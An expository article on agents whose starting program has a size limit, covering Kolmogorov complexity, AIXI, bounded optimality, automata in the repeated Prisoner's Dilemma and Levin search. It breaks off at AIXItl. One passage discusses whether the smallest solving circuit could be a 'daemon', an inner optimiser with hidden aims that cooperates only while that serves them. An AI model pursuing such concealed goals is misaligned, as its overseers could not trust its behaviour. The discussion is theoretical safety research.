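# Agents of limited program length: what a size limit can and cannot guarantee

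## Programs, their length, and the reasons for limiting it

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a robot or a mail-sorting machine. An artificial agent's choices are made by a program whose length can be counted in bits, so a designer can limit that length before the agent receives any input. Several lines of theory bear on what such a limit achieves. The oldest dates from the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently came to measure the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In the 1990s, computer scientists asked which program is best for an agent whose machine has limited memory. More recently, AI safety researchers have asked whether the smallest solution to a problem could still pursue aims of its own.

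### Agents, policies and programs

The agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment then returns a perception, which consists of an ordinary observation and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) treats both the agent and the environment as programs. Their roles are symmetric except for the reward, since each program reads the other's output and has a private work tape.

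A policy is a mathematical function that takes everything the agent has observed so far and returns its next action. Only the program that computes the policy has a speed and working parts. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes the policy, which it calls the "agent function", from the "agent program", because many different programs can compute the same policy.

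Altair (2024) points out in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* that an agent can reach the end of a maze without loops by always keeping to the left-hand wall. A few lines of code can compute that rule. A lookup table, which stores the action to take for every possible sequence of observations, could behave identically. But if each observation is a single yes or no, a table that covers fifty cycles needs about 2^50 rows, roughly a million billion, for the last cycle alone.

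Many policies have no usable program. Russell and Subramanian's example is perfect play in tournament chess. A program could find the right move by searching the game to its end, but it would lose on time before it finished, so it would not carry out the policy of perfect play. They therefore compare only the programs that a given machine can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Because this number is finite, at least one of those programs has the best expected score under tournament conditions.

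An agent's *starting program* is the code and data it has before its first observation. A *length limit* is an upper bound of l bits on that program.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it in some fixed language. For example, a program can print a string of a million zeros with a loop. The loop has a fixed size and the number 1,000,000 takes about 20 bits to write down, so the program is much shorter than its output.

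A program can always print the record of a million fair coin tosses by quoting it in full, which takes a million bits plus a small overhead, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain why in *Algorithmic Information Theory* by counting programs. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string. So of the 2^1,000,000 possible records, fewer than one in a million have a program shorter than 999,980 bits.

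Most data lie between these extremes. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the record of a million flips shrinks to about 469,000 bits. The first million binary digits of π look like fair coin flips, yet a short program prints them.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. The program runs on a fixed *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, given a suitable translator. The invariance theorem states that the values of K(x) on any two universal machines differ by at most a constant C, which is the same for every x. The proof takes C to be the length of a compiler from one machine's language to the other's. C can be large, which matters when the limit is a specific number of bits.

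No program can compute K for every string. One can find shorter programs for x, but there is in general no way to know that one has found the shortest. The bits in an agent's starting program are easy to count, and if there are l of them, the agent's policy has a description of at most l bits. But a long program doesn't show that the policy lacks a short description, since a designer can pad ten lines of code with a gigabyte of unused data.

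### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

Program length can also serve as a measure of how plausible a hypothesis is. Feed a universal machine an endless run of fair coin flips in place of a program. Most runs yield nothing of interest, but some begin with a working program, and a particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The Solomonoff prior of a string z is the probability that the machine's output begins with z:

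M(z) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with z.

Strictly, the sum runs over minimal programs, those that the machine has read exactly to the end when it writes the last bit of z. A program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight. Troiani and Murfet (2026) summarize the result in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* by saying that a string is likely if it has many short explanations.

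A predictor that uses this prior learns to predict any computable sequence. Its error at each step is one minus the probability it gave to the bit that came next. Hutter derives that the squares of these errors, summed over the whole infinite sequence, total at most about 0.35 times the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the total stays below 350, so the probability the predictor gives to the correct next bit must approach 1. But nobody can compute the prior exactly.

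AIXI is Hutter's extension of this predictor to an agent. It considers every environment program q consistent with the history so far and weights each by 2^(−ℓ(q)). It then works out how much future reward each possible policy would earn in each environment, and takes the next action of the policy with the highest weighted total. Here ℓ(q) is the length of the environment program, and the definition places no limit on the length of the agent's own program.

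AIXI is defined so that no agent earns more reward on average under AIXI's prior, but this does not guarantee that it does well in every environment. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, an online demonstration of such agents, notes that environments can contain traps that an agent cannot recover from, and that AIXI's reward need not approach the best attainable even in the long run, because it may explore too little. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, nonetheless treat this theory as the endpoint of the machine intelligence scale. AIXI is uncomputable. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs within fixed limits on length and running time.

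### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

AIXI's definition fits on one line, yet Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, observe that an actual agent built to it would compute forever and never act. A short description says very little about how much work it sets in motion, so it helps to keep four quantities apart:

- the length of the starting program, in bits;
- the running time, counted here as computing steps between an observation and the next action;
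- the working memory, meaning scratch space that the program fills while it works out one action and then clears;
- the size of the agent's state after it has learned, meaning everything it carries over from one cycle to the next.

Suppose an agent sees one bit per cycle, remembers the last twenty, and has to guess the next. There are 2^20 possible patterns of twenty bits, so a table with one guess for each pattern takes up about a million bits.

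The designer can write the full table into the program. The starting program is then over a million bits long, but each guess takes a single look-up and the agent carries over only the last twenty bits. Alternatively, a program of a few lines can start with an empty table and record which bit came after each pattern. After a long run the table is full, and the million bits are in the agent's state instead. If a fixed rule determines each bit in the stream from the twenty before it, and every pattern has come up, the agent that learned its table may guess exactly like the one that started with it.

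The designer might also have a formula for the table. A wasteful program could then write out all the entries in every cycle, pick the one it needs and erase the rest. This requires a large working memory but keeps the code and the state small. Using more memory also takes time, since filling a million cells takes at least about a million steps, or a millisecond at a billion steps per second. A program with no table could treat the last twenty bits as a number, apply a fixed scrambling rule to it 2^64 times, and guess the final digit of the result. At a billion rounds per second, each guess would take more than 580 years.

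| Version of the agent | Starting program | Steps per guess | Working memory | State carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table written in by the designer | over 1,000,000 bits | a few | tiny | 20 bits |
| Table learned from the stream | a few lines | a few | tiny | about 1,000,000 bits |
| Table rebuilt for every guess | a few lines | a few million | about 1,000,000 bits | 20 bits |
| Scrambling rule applied 2^64 times | a few lines | over 10^19 | tiny | 20 bits |

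A rule that acts on twenty bits must begin to repeat within 2^20 rounds, so a better program than the slow version could detect the cycle and reach the same guess quickly. Running time is therefore a property of the program rather than the policy, and two programs for the same policy can differ as widely in running time as in length.

The amount of memory a state takes up is different from the length of its shortest description. A table computed from a formula may fill a million bits of memory, but the formula describes it completely. A table learned from a stream of coin flips has no such short description. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* gives an extreme case: a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner looks, its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's length. A closed, deterministic program cannot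 increase its own description length, apart from the few bits needed to specify when to stop, but a million random changes from outside can. An agent is not closed, because every observation is a change from outside, so a limit on the starting program does not by itself limit the description length of what the agent becomes.

Karpathy's *microgpt* shows the difference between a program and what it learns. It is a single file of 200 lines of Python containing the whole algorithm for training and running a GPT, a network that learns to predict text. The file fixes how the network learns, but the network's final parameter values depend on the documents it trains on.

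### What a length limit might guarantee

People who propose or study limits on program length have hoped for five rather different things from them.

1. *Good performance for its size.* A short program cannot do everything, but it might do as well as any program of its length can. Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if its program is the best that its machine can run in a given class of environments. The standard is one that some program can always meet, since a machine with finite memory holds finitely many programs.

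2. *Generalisation to new cases.* A rule too short to have memorised its examples may have caught a pattern that holds beyond them. There are theorems in this direction for rules that sort cases into classes. As Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, summarises them, the shorter the rule's description in bits, the tighter the bound on its generalisation.

3. *A non-trivial inner structure.* Altair proposes a length limit as a way to exclude lookup tables, in the hope that the policies which still perform well have something like a model of the world, a planner and a representation of values inside them. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, puts numbers on the first step: even under the most efficient encoding, a table keeps growing with its number of entries. The limit must not be too tight, Altair adds, or no good policy will fit under it. The wider conjecture, which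 the later post *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* takes up, is that a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one.

4. *Checkability.* A short program gives an inspector less to read. A person, or another program, might then be able to establish what the agent will do before anyone switches it on.

5. *Absence of hidden goals.* Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon". The word stands for a reasoner with aims of its own, which solves the problem only as long as doing so serves those aims. Later writers speak of inner optimisers, parts of a learned program that search for ways to reach a goal. Christiano's intuition is that if such a reasoner has to work out whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could skip the deliberation and simply predict well. But the size of a circuit is closer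 to running time than to program length, because a circuit has no loops and each of its gates does its work once. The hope therefore comes in two versions, one about short programs and one about fast ones.

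## The best agent within a size limit

Once a designer has limited the size of an agent's program, the natural question is which program within that limit is best. Russell and Subramanian based a definition of rational behaviour on this question, after considering three older standards that they thought either impossible to meet or of little practical use.

### From perfect rationality to bounded optimality

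For example, a machine might sort letters into bins by reading their addresses, with a new letter arriving about every ten seconds.

*Perfect rationality* requires the machine to take, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. Utility is a number measuring how good an outcome is for the designer's purposes. Working out the best action takes time, so no machine meets this standard in a nontrivial environment.

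*Calculative rationality* requires only that the machine eventually return the action that would have been right when it began to deliberate. Russell and Subramanian describe this as the notion that AI research actually studied. Because it sets no time limit, a letter sorter can satisfy it and still jam on every letter, as can a chess program that takes 10^50 times too long over a move.

An agent with *metalevel rationality* finds the best combination of computation and action for each decision, counting the time that the computation takes. I. J. Good proposed a version of this in 1971. But choosing which computation to run is also a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem.

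The economist Herbert Simon proposed a more modest idea called *satisficing*, in which an agent deliberates until some option reaches a preset "aspiration level" and then stops. A satisficing sorter might accept the first reading that is 95 percent likely to be right. Russell and Subramanian grant that this describes many real decision-makers, and that for certain problems one can calculate the best level. They object that only the level varies, which leaves open whether an agent built differently would do better.

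*Bounded optimality* does ask this, because it compares whole programs. Let M be the machine and L(M) the set of all programs it can run. A program p* is bounded-optimal if

p* = the program p in L(M) that maximises V(p), where V(p) = the sum over environments E of w(E) × U(p, E).

Here w(E) is the probability of environment E, and U(p, E) is the utility of the whole history produced when M runs p in E. This history includes any jams and late answers, so U already accounts for the effects of slow thinking and no separate penalty is needed. The utility function is the designer's, and the program need not contain a representation of it.

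### Why a best program exists, and what that is worth

There are fewer than 2^(l+1) programs of at most l bits, so at least one of them is bounded-optimal, as on the chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory. Several may tie for best.

Without a limit on program length, there may be no best program. Suppose the task is to write down a whole number n, for a reward of 1 − 1/n. Whatever number one program writes, another can write a larger one and earn more. With a limit, some permitted program writes the largest number that any permitted program can write, so no other permitted program earns more.

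This argument uses no facts about the task. It holds just as well for a limit of ten bits, under which the best program is probably useless. A bounded-optimal chess program could lose every game to grandmasters if no other program that fits in the machine's memory would do better. The guarantee also depends on the designer's choice of environments and probabilities, so a program that is best against one population of opponents may do badly against another.

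Raising the limit can't lower the best attainable score, because every program that fitted before still fits. How much it helps depends on the environment, and the best way to use the bits may not be obvious. Consider again the agent that guesses the next bit from a table of about a million entries, and suppose coin flips determined the entries. If the limit allows only half a million bits, the agent could store half the table and guess the rest, and be right 75 percent of the time. By Shannon's theory of lossy compression, a code that spreads its errors over the whole table can get close to 89 percent with the same number of bits. But the machine then has to decode the table before it can act, and decoding the best code may take longer than the deadline allows.

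Russell and Subramanian expected bounded-optimal designs to be "rather arcane". They agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who discussed how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students and concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating. The proof that a best program exists does not show which program it is, and trying every candidate means searching an exponentially large set.

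### A mail sorter that is provably the best of its kind

Russell and Subramanian severely restrict the class of programs so that they can find a bounded-optimal one, not just prove that one exists. Their agent has a fixed stock of decision procedures, each of which takes a known time to run and recommends an action of known expected quality. A program is a sequence of these procedures. When a signal indicates that the next letter is arriving, the machine acts on the best recommendation it has so far.

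If the designer knows the deadline exactly, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If each second of running time reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest quality minus c times its running time. When the deadline is random, a sequence of procedures may do better, because a quick one can provide a result if the interruption comes early.

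In their small example, the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, and three procedures are available:

- one takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2;
- one takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5;
- one takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7.

Suppose the machine runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one. The deadline falls between seconds 2 and 7 with probability 0.5, which yields 0.2, and after second 7 with probability 0.3, which yields 0.5. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The slow, high-quality procedure alone is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure alone is also worth 0.25, so the best program here is not unique.

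For larger stocks of procedures, they give an algorithm that builds the best sequence step by step. With n procedures of total running time L, it needs on the order of n²L steps. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, that is about 1.3 million steps. Comparing sequences directly would mean checking 2^40, or about a trillion, even after discarding those in the wrong order.

They then simulated a mail sorter with 40 neural networks of this kind. They assumed that a network's accuracy rises with its running time t as 1 − e^(−0.9t), which gives 59 percent after one second and 97 percent after four. Performance peaked at about six letters a minute. At that rate the optimal sequence beat the best single network by about 7 percent on the same hardware, and its performance fell less as arrival times became more irregular. The gain is modest and comes from an idealised model, but the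 result is unusual because it includes a proof that no other program in the class does better.

The designer does not need to know the procedures in advance. Russell and Subramanian show that if a learning algorithm finds procedures within ε of the best for their running times, and estimates their quality to within δ, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ, with high probability. In this theorem, the learning algorithm is separate from the agent. They warn that an agent that does its own learning may have no stable best design if its program is too small, and may have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete.

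### Asymptotic bounded optimality

The best program may change if the machine is slightly faster or has slightly more memory. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, modelled on how computer scientists compare algorithms. For example, a sorting method is considered efficient if its running time, ignoring constant factors, grows as slowly as possible with the length of the list.

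A program p is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(p, kM, n) ≥ V*(p′, M, n) for every program p′ and every n > n₀.

Here n measures the complexity of the environment, V* is the worst score a program gets in any environment of that complexity, and kM is the same machine with k times the speed or k times the memory. The program p would match any other program if p ran on a machine that was better by a fixed factor. The definition is informative only if k is not enormous. It allows for a better machine, but p has to remain the same program throughout.

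This looser standard allows a single program to cope with any time pressure. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 unit, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the latest answer. Suppose a rival knows that the deadline is at time t and has tuned itself accordingly. Some deadline in the doubling series lies between t and 2t, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t in total. So on a machine four times as fast, the general program has an equally good answer by time t. (If the component procedures are themselves only asymptotically optimal, their own constants multiply the four.)

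The program also needs a way to determine when to stop. If there is a deadline, a signal that it has arrived is enough. If waiting only costs money, the designer can supply an aspiration level, as in Simon's scheme, but set it to the quality that the best specialised program would reach.

Russell and Subramanian conjecture that good designs will be stable across a wide range of machines, as long as the machine is neither too small nor too powerful. A slight change in the size of a very small machine can completely change the optimal design, while a program on a very powerful machine can compute the classically correct action. Their conjecture is speculative and their own agents are very simple, so there is little reason to expect the best program for l bits to resemble the best one for l + 1 when the length limit is tight.

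### An agent that its environment computes

Russell and Subramanian's machine is separate from its environment. Letters can jam it, but nothing in the environment can rewrite its program or switch it off. Orseau and Ring remove this separation in stages.

The first step combines bounded optimality with Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. In each cycle, a self-modifying agent outputs an action and the program it will run in the next cycle. Each of these programs must finish within a fixed number of steps, and its code and working memory together must fit within a fixed number of bits. At this stage, the size limit applies to every later version of the agent.

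In the next stage, the environment holds the agent's code and can alter it. Orseau and Ring point out that no agent can then do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, some environment reads the code, gives that agent zero reward in every cycle, and gives all others the full reward.

In the final version, the environment also does the agent's computing. The example is a grid such as Conway's Game of Life, in which cells switch on and off according to a fixed local rule. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside the patch, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best starting program is the arrangement of cells that keeps the heart intact for the longest expected time. No separate limit on running time is needed, because the grid determines how much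 computation the agent gets.

Write π₁ for the agent's starting program and π₂, π₃ and so on for what the environment turns it into. The definition is then

π* = the program π₁ of at most l bits that maximises V(π₁), where

V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = the sum over π_t of ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) × [γ_t u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)].

The function ρ gives the probability that the environment next produces π_t, u is the utility of the history so far, and γ_t is the weight on step t. The programmers choose only π₁, and everything after that follows from ρ.

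Orseau and Ring add the length limit because the optimal program in the formula may otherwise be infinitely long. Nothing is known about the environment before the first step, and a program that stored a response for each possible environment would always have one more to prepare for. A limit of l bits makes the class of programs finite again. Orseau and Ring think the limit is a reasonable parameter for any realistic model and interpret it as the number of bits that programmers are ready to write.

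Orseau and Ring note that the limit applies only to the first program. After the first step, the environment's computation determines the agent's length, so later versions can be longer than l bits. In the grid, the agent may spread beyond its original patch or drift away from it, and the boundary between agent and surroundings may disappear. The definition therefore picks out the best starting program, and how far the agent outgrows it depends on what it takes in from outside. The definition also assumes a ρ that describes the real world, and Orseau and Ring say they greatly lack insight into this ρ.

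### Machines with too little memory to betray each other

A tighter size limit never raises the best score a single agent can attain in a fixed environment. It can raise that score when the environment contains other agents under the same limit, because the limit affects their behaviour too.

The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 points and the other gets nothing. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

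Repeating the game a known number of times does not help perfectly rational players. In round 100 of 100, there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change this, they defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each ends up with 100 points instead of the 300 they would get by cooperating throughout.

Now suppose that each player is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states, each of which specifies an action. After every round, the machine's current state and the other player's move determine its next state. Grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever, needs just two states.

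A 50-state machine playing 100 rounds against this partner receives the same input every round as long as it cooperates. Its next state then depends only on its current state, so once a state recurs, the machine repeats the same loop of states. With 50 states, one must recur by round 51. If the machine has not defected by round 50, it cooperates in every state in the loop, so it will never defect.

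A machine that first defects in round k, and keeps defecting while the partner punishes it, scores

3(k − 1) + 4 + (100 − k) = 2k + 101.

Steady cooperation scores 300, so betrayal improves the score only in round 100, when it brings the total to 301. The 50-state machine can score at most 201 by defecting, which it does in round 50, and a 99-state machine can score at most 299. If neither player can have more than 99 states, two grim triggers are therefore in *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player gains by changing machines alone. Aaronson's general condition for N rounds is a limit of at least 2 and fewer than N states.

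The general theorems reach much larger machines. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved the original result, and Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, summarises it along with a sharper version by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis from 1994. For a game of n rounds with the payoffs above:

- If both machines have between n^(1/k) and n^k states for some whole number k, and n is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/k points per round (Neyman).
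- If at least one machine has fewer than 2^(cn) states, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)), and n is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − ε (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis).
- If both machines have at least 2^(n−1) states, they defect in every round of every equilibrium (also Papadimitriou and Yannakakis).

These conditions are easier to read as amounts of memory, since a machine with 2^b states carries b bits from one round to the next. For ε = 0.1, c is about 0.0076, so in a game of 10,000 rounds one of the machines may carry at most about 75 bits. For 100 rounds, the same formula allows fewer than two states, so the theorem is not useful there, but the simple looping argument covers short games.

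A machine with more than n states can count the rounds, so the strategies in the proof have to use up the machine's spare memory. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, outlines the method. Each machine first plays a string of moves, its "business card", and the two machines then even out the resulting difference in score. They then alternate between long stretches of cooperation and short tests, in which each plays back a combination of the two cards. Any mistake leads to permanent defection. The states that store the cards cannot be used to plan a late betrayal.

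A machine with 100 states playing against a two-state grim trigger can count to the last round and defect there. It gets 301 points and its partner gets 297, so that particular equilibrium no longer holds, though others close to full cooperation may remain. The main theorem in Neyman's later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, restricts only the smaller machine, whose size must grow with the number of rounds but more slowly than exponentially. If every machine is exponentially large, the limit has no effect. Yue and Mengrui still call the cooperative result fragile in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, because a player who gets a larger automaton can earn more.

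In zero-sum games, a machine exponentially larger than its opponent can win almost every round. Neyman reports results by Elchanan Ben-Porath on games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the smaller machine has n states, or log₂ n bits of memory. If the larger machine's size grows more slowly than exponentially in n, the smaller one can still roughly break even in the long run by repeating a long random sequence. If the larger machine has somewhat more than 2^n states, or just over n bits of memory, it can try random guesses at its opponent's cycle until one fits, and after that it almost always wins.

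All these results cap the number of states but don't penalize states within the cap. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead subtracts a tiny amount from each player's payoff in every round for each state in their machine, in a game that never ends. When two grim triggers play each other, neither uses its punishing state, so each player can avoid part of the penalty by dropping that state. The partner then faces a machine that cooperates unconditionally and can exploit it. Rubinstein requires each machine to remain optimal at every stage of play, which rules out permanent cooperation.

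Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, calculate the highest fee at which cooperation can survive if the machines need only be optimal at the start. They use a two-state machine that enters its punishing state even when nobody has cheated. It defects in the opening round, then cooperates as long as its partner does, and returns to the defecting state if its partner defects. With a fee of λ per state, two such machines each earn 3 − 2λ per round in the long run. A player who always defects against this machine alternates between 1 and 4 points, and so earns 2.5 − λ. Cooperation therefore holds if λ is at most 0.5, and by their general formula, no other pair of machines can sustain it at a higher fee with these payoffs. Their proof uses the same looping argument as the 50-state example.

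A penalty on complexity can also favour cooperation. Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) considers a game with a known last round in which players value later rewards less. The extra gain from betraying in the last round may then be smaller than the penalty for keeping track of the round number. So whether the penalty helps or hurts cooperation depends on whether counting rounds or threatening punishment incurs more of it.

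These theorems are mainly about memory, and they apply only in part to program length. Fifty states amount to less than six bits of memory, while a program of a few lines with seven bits of memory can count to 100. According to Muhammad and Joseph, Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that cooperation also survives between Turing machines of restricted size. A Turing machine has unlimited scratch space, so it can count to any number, but its program has to specify where to stop, and a short program can't do that if the number has no short description. For a game of 100 rounds, a limit tight enough to keep the program from specifying the number would leave room for very little else.

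The looping argument also depends on constant input. If the machine could read a clock, or if its partner's moves changed near the end, two states might be enough for it to betray at the right moment.

### Paying for information per decision

Another approach puts a price on each decision instead of limiting the machine. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe an agent that trades expected utility against the cost of processing information. The agent starts with default probabilities p₀(a) for its possible actions a. After an observation it moves to new probabilities p(a), and it pays more the further it moves. In the standard form, it chooses p to maximise

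the sum over a of p(a)U(a) − (1/β) × the sum over a of p(a) ln(p(a)/p₀(a)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from p₀. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from p₀. The best choice makes p(a) proportional to p₀(a) × e^(βU(a)). If the default probabilities are all equal, this becomes the logit rule familiar from economics, as *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) notes.

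Suppose there are two actions with utilities 1 and 0, and the default is to choose between them by tossing a coin. At β = 1, the agent picks the better action 73 percent of the time and uses about 0.16 bits of information. At β = 5, it picks the better action 99 percent of the time and uses 0.94 bits. In the limit as β goes to infinity, it always picks the better action and uses one bit, which is ordinary maximisation of expected utility.

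*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) interprets the penalty physically, as the capacity of a channel that carries the decision to whatever executes it. This helps show why limiting the penalty does not limit program length. The formula contains only the probabilities of actions, so two programs that compute the same policy always have the same penalty, whatever their lengths. For example, a gigabyte of code that leaves the default probabilities unchanged has no penalty, while a dozen lines that pick one action out of a million equally likely ones have a penalty of about 20 bits at every decision.

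The gap can be just as wide in the other direction. The agent with a million coin flips written into its table has a very long starting program, but each guess is a choice between two options, so it never needs more than one bit per decision when the default is a coin toss.

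## Searching through all short programs: Levin search and AIXItl

A computer could in principle find the best program of at most l bits by trying all of them. It can't run them one after another, because some programs never stop and there is no general way to identify all of these in advance. In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin published a schedule for running the programs that avoids this problem. Later work extended the idea from single problems to agents.

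### Levin search

Levin search is for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, for example, but multiplying two proposed factors to check them is easy. The search runs every program in parallel and gives each a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program p of l(p) bits gets a share of 2^(−l(p)). To keep the shares from adding up to more than 1, no program must be the beginning of another. If the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, their shares would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

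A machine that does one thing at a time can get the same effect in rounds, as Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, describes:

1. Set a budget T of one step.
2. Run each program p for at most 2^(−l(p)) × T steps, including the time it takes to check the output.
3. If an output passes the check, stop.
4. Otherwise double T and return to step 2.

Each round runs only finitely many programs, because a program longer than log₂ T bits would get less than one step. A program that loops forever delays the others only by its share of the round's steps.

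The bound on the total time follows from the shares. Suppose that p solves the problem, and that running p and checking its answer takes time(p) steps. After S steps of search, p has had 2^(−l(p)) × S of them, so it has finished by the time S reaches

S = 2^(l(p)) × time(p).

The search may end sooner if another program succeeds first. Working in rounds repeats some computation, but this increases the running time by only a small constant factor. Nobody has to know p in advance, and the bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including the best one.

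For a solver that needs 1,000 steps, on a machine that performs a billion steps per second, the bound works out as follows.

| Length of the solver | Steps of search | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 10^9 | 1 second |
| 40 bits | about 10^15 | 13 days |
| 60 bits | about 10^21 | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | about 10^33 | 4 × 10^16 years |

A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text. But the factor 2^(l(p)) depends only on the solver, not on the size of the problem, so by the usual standard in computer science, Levin search is as fast as the best solver up to a constant factor. Schmidhuber quotes Levin on such constants: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite."

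A cruder version does not use program lengths. It numbers the programs and runs the first program at every second step, the second at every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1213121412131215. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, points out that this version is at most a constant factor slower than Levin's. This is because Levin search is itself a program on the list, so it gets a fixed share of the steps.

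Levin search depends on its checker. If the check is slow, every trial is slow. For any wrong answer, some program will print it, and the search returns the first output that passes, so if the checker accepts some wrong answers, the search may return one of them. Many problems have no suitable check. Levin search can look for an assignment of true and false that satisfies a logical formula, because it can test any candidate quickly, but it has no comparable test to confirm that no such assignment exists. Hutter also lists reinforcement learning, the problem that AIXI addresses, among the problems that Levin search does not suit.

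### Proofs in place of a checker

Hutter's algorithm replaces the check with a mathematical proof. It starts from a precise specification of the problem, which may be a program p* that is correct but slow, and looks for faster programs that provably compute the same function. Three processes share the machine:

- The first gets 10 percent of the time and goes through all proofs in a formal logic. Whenever a proof establishes that some program p always gives the same answer as p*, and never takes longer than a stated bound t, this process adds p and t to a list.
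- The second also gets 10 percent. It works out what each listed bound amounts to for the current input x, and divides its time among them by length, as in Levin search.
- The third gets 80 percent. It runs the program with the lowest bound found so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches to a better program whenever the list offers one.

For any program p that has such a proof, with bound t_p, the total time on input x is at most

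5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (the time needed to compute t_p(x)) + c_p.

The factor of 5 comes from the third process. The first run long enough for p to finish has a time limit of at most twice t_p(x). That run and all the shorter runs before it take less than four times t_p(x) in total. Since this process gets only 80 percent of the machine's time, the bound becomes 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p(x).

The exponential part of the search time is now in the other two terms. The constant d_p is 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)), but it multiplies only the time needed to compute the bound, which is usually short. The constant c_p doubles with every extra bit of proof length, and for a 1,000-bit proof it is at least on the order of 10^300 steps. Since c_p does not depend on the input, a machine that stores the proofs it has found spends this time only once.

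Hutter gives the example of multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes about n^2.81 steps times a constant. Given the schoolbook method as p*, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as Strassen's once the matrices are large enough. The same is true of any faster method with a provable time bound, even an undiscovered one. Hutter calls the bounds on the constants "tremendous", and suspects that searches for asymptotically fastest programs tend to produce programs that are slow on inputs of practical size.

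Hutter's second theorem limits how much extra code a program needs to run fast, for example to handle special cases or store intermediate results. The search can use the shortest program that is provably equivalent to p* as its specification. The resulting program is longer than this specification only by the fixed code of the search, and it is as fast as any provably correct program up to the factor of 5 and the two constants. In this sense, the fastest program for a function is among the shortest that provably compute it. A longer program may still save a very large number of steps, but it cannot improve how the running time grows with the input.

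Strictly, the combined program has no proof of correctness in the logic it searches. Such a proof would let the logic prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Hutter's own proof uses reasoning from outside that logic.

Requiring a proof also avoids the difficulty that some problems have no fastest program, as Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem showed in 1967. Every program that solves such a problem has a faster successor, the successors grow in size, and no algorithm can generate the whole series. Hutter's algorithm considers only programs with proofs of correctness and running time, so its guarantee does not extend to the rest of such a series. Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine also relies on proof search, rewriting its own code when it can prove that the change is an improvement.

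### AIXItl

An agent usually can't check an action before taking it, because the reward depends on an unknown environment and may come much later. AIXI ranks policies by their expected reward over all environment programs, weighted by length, but no program can compute this ranking exactly.

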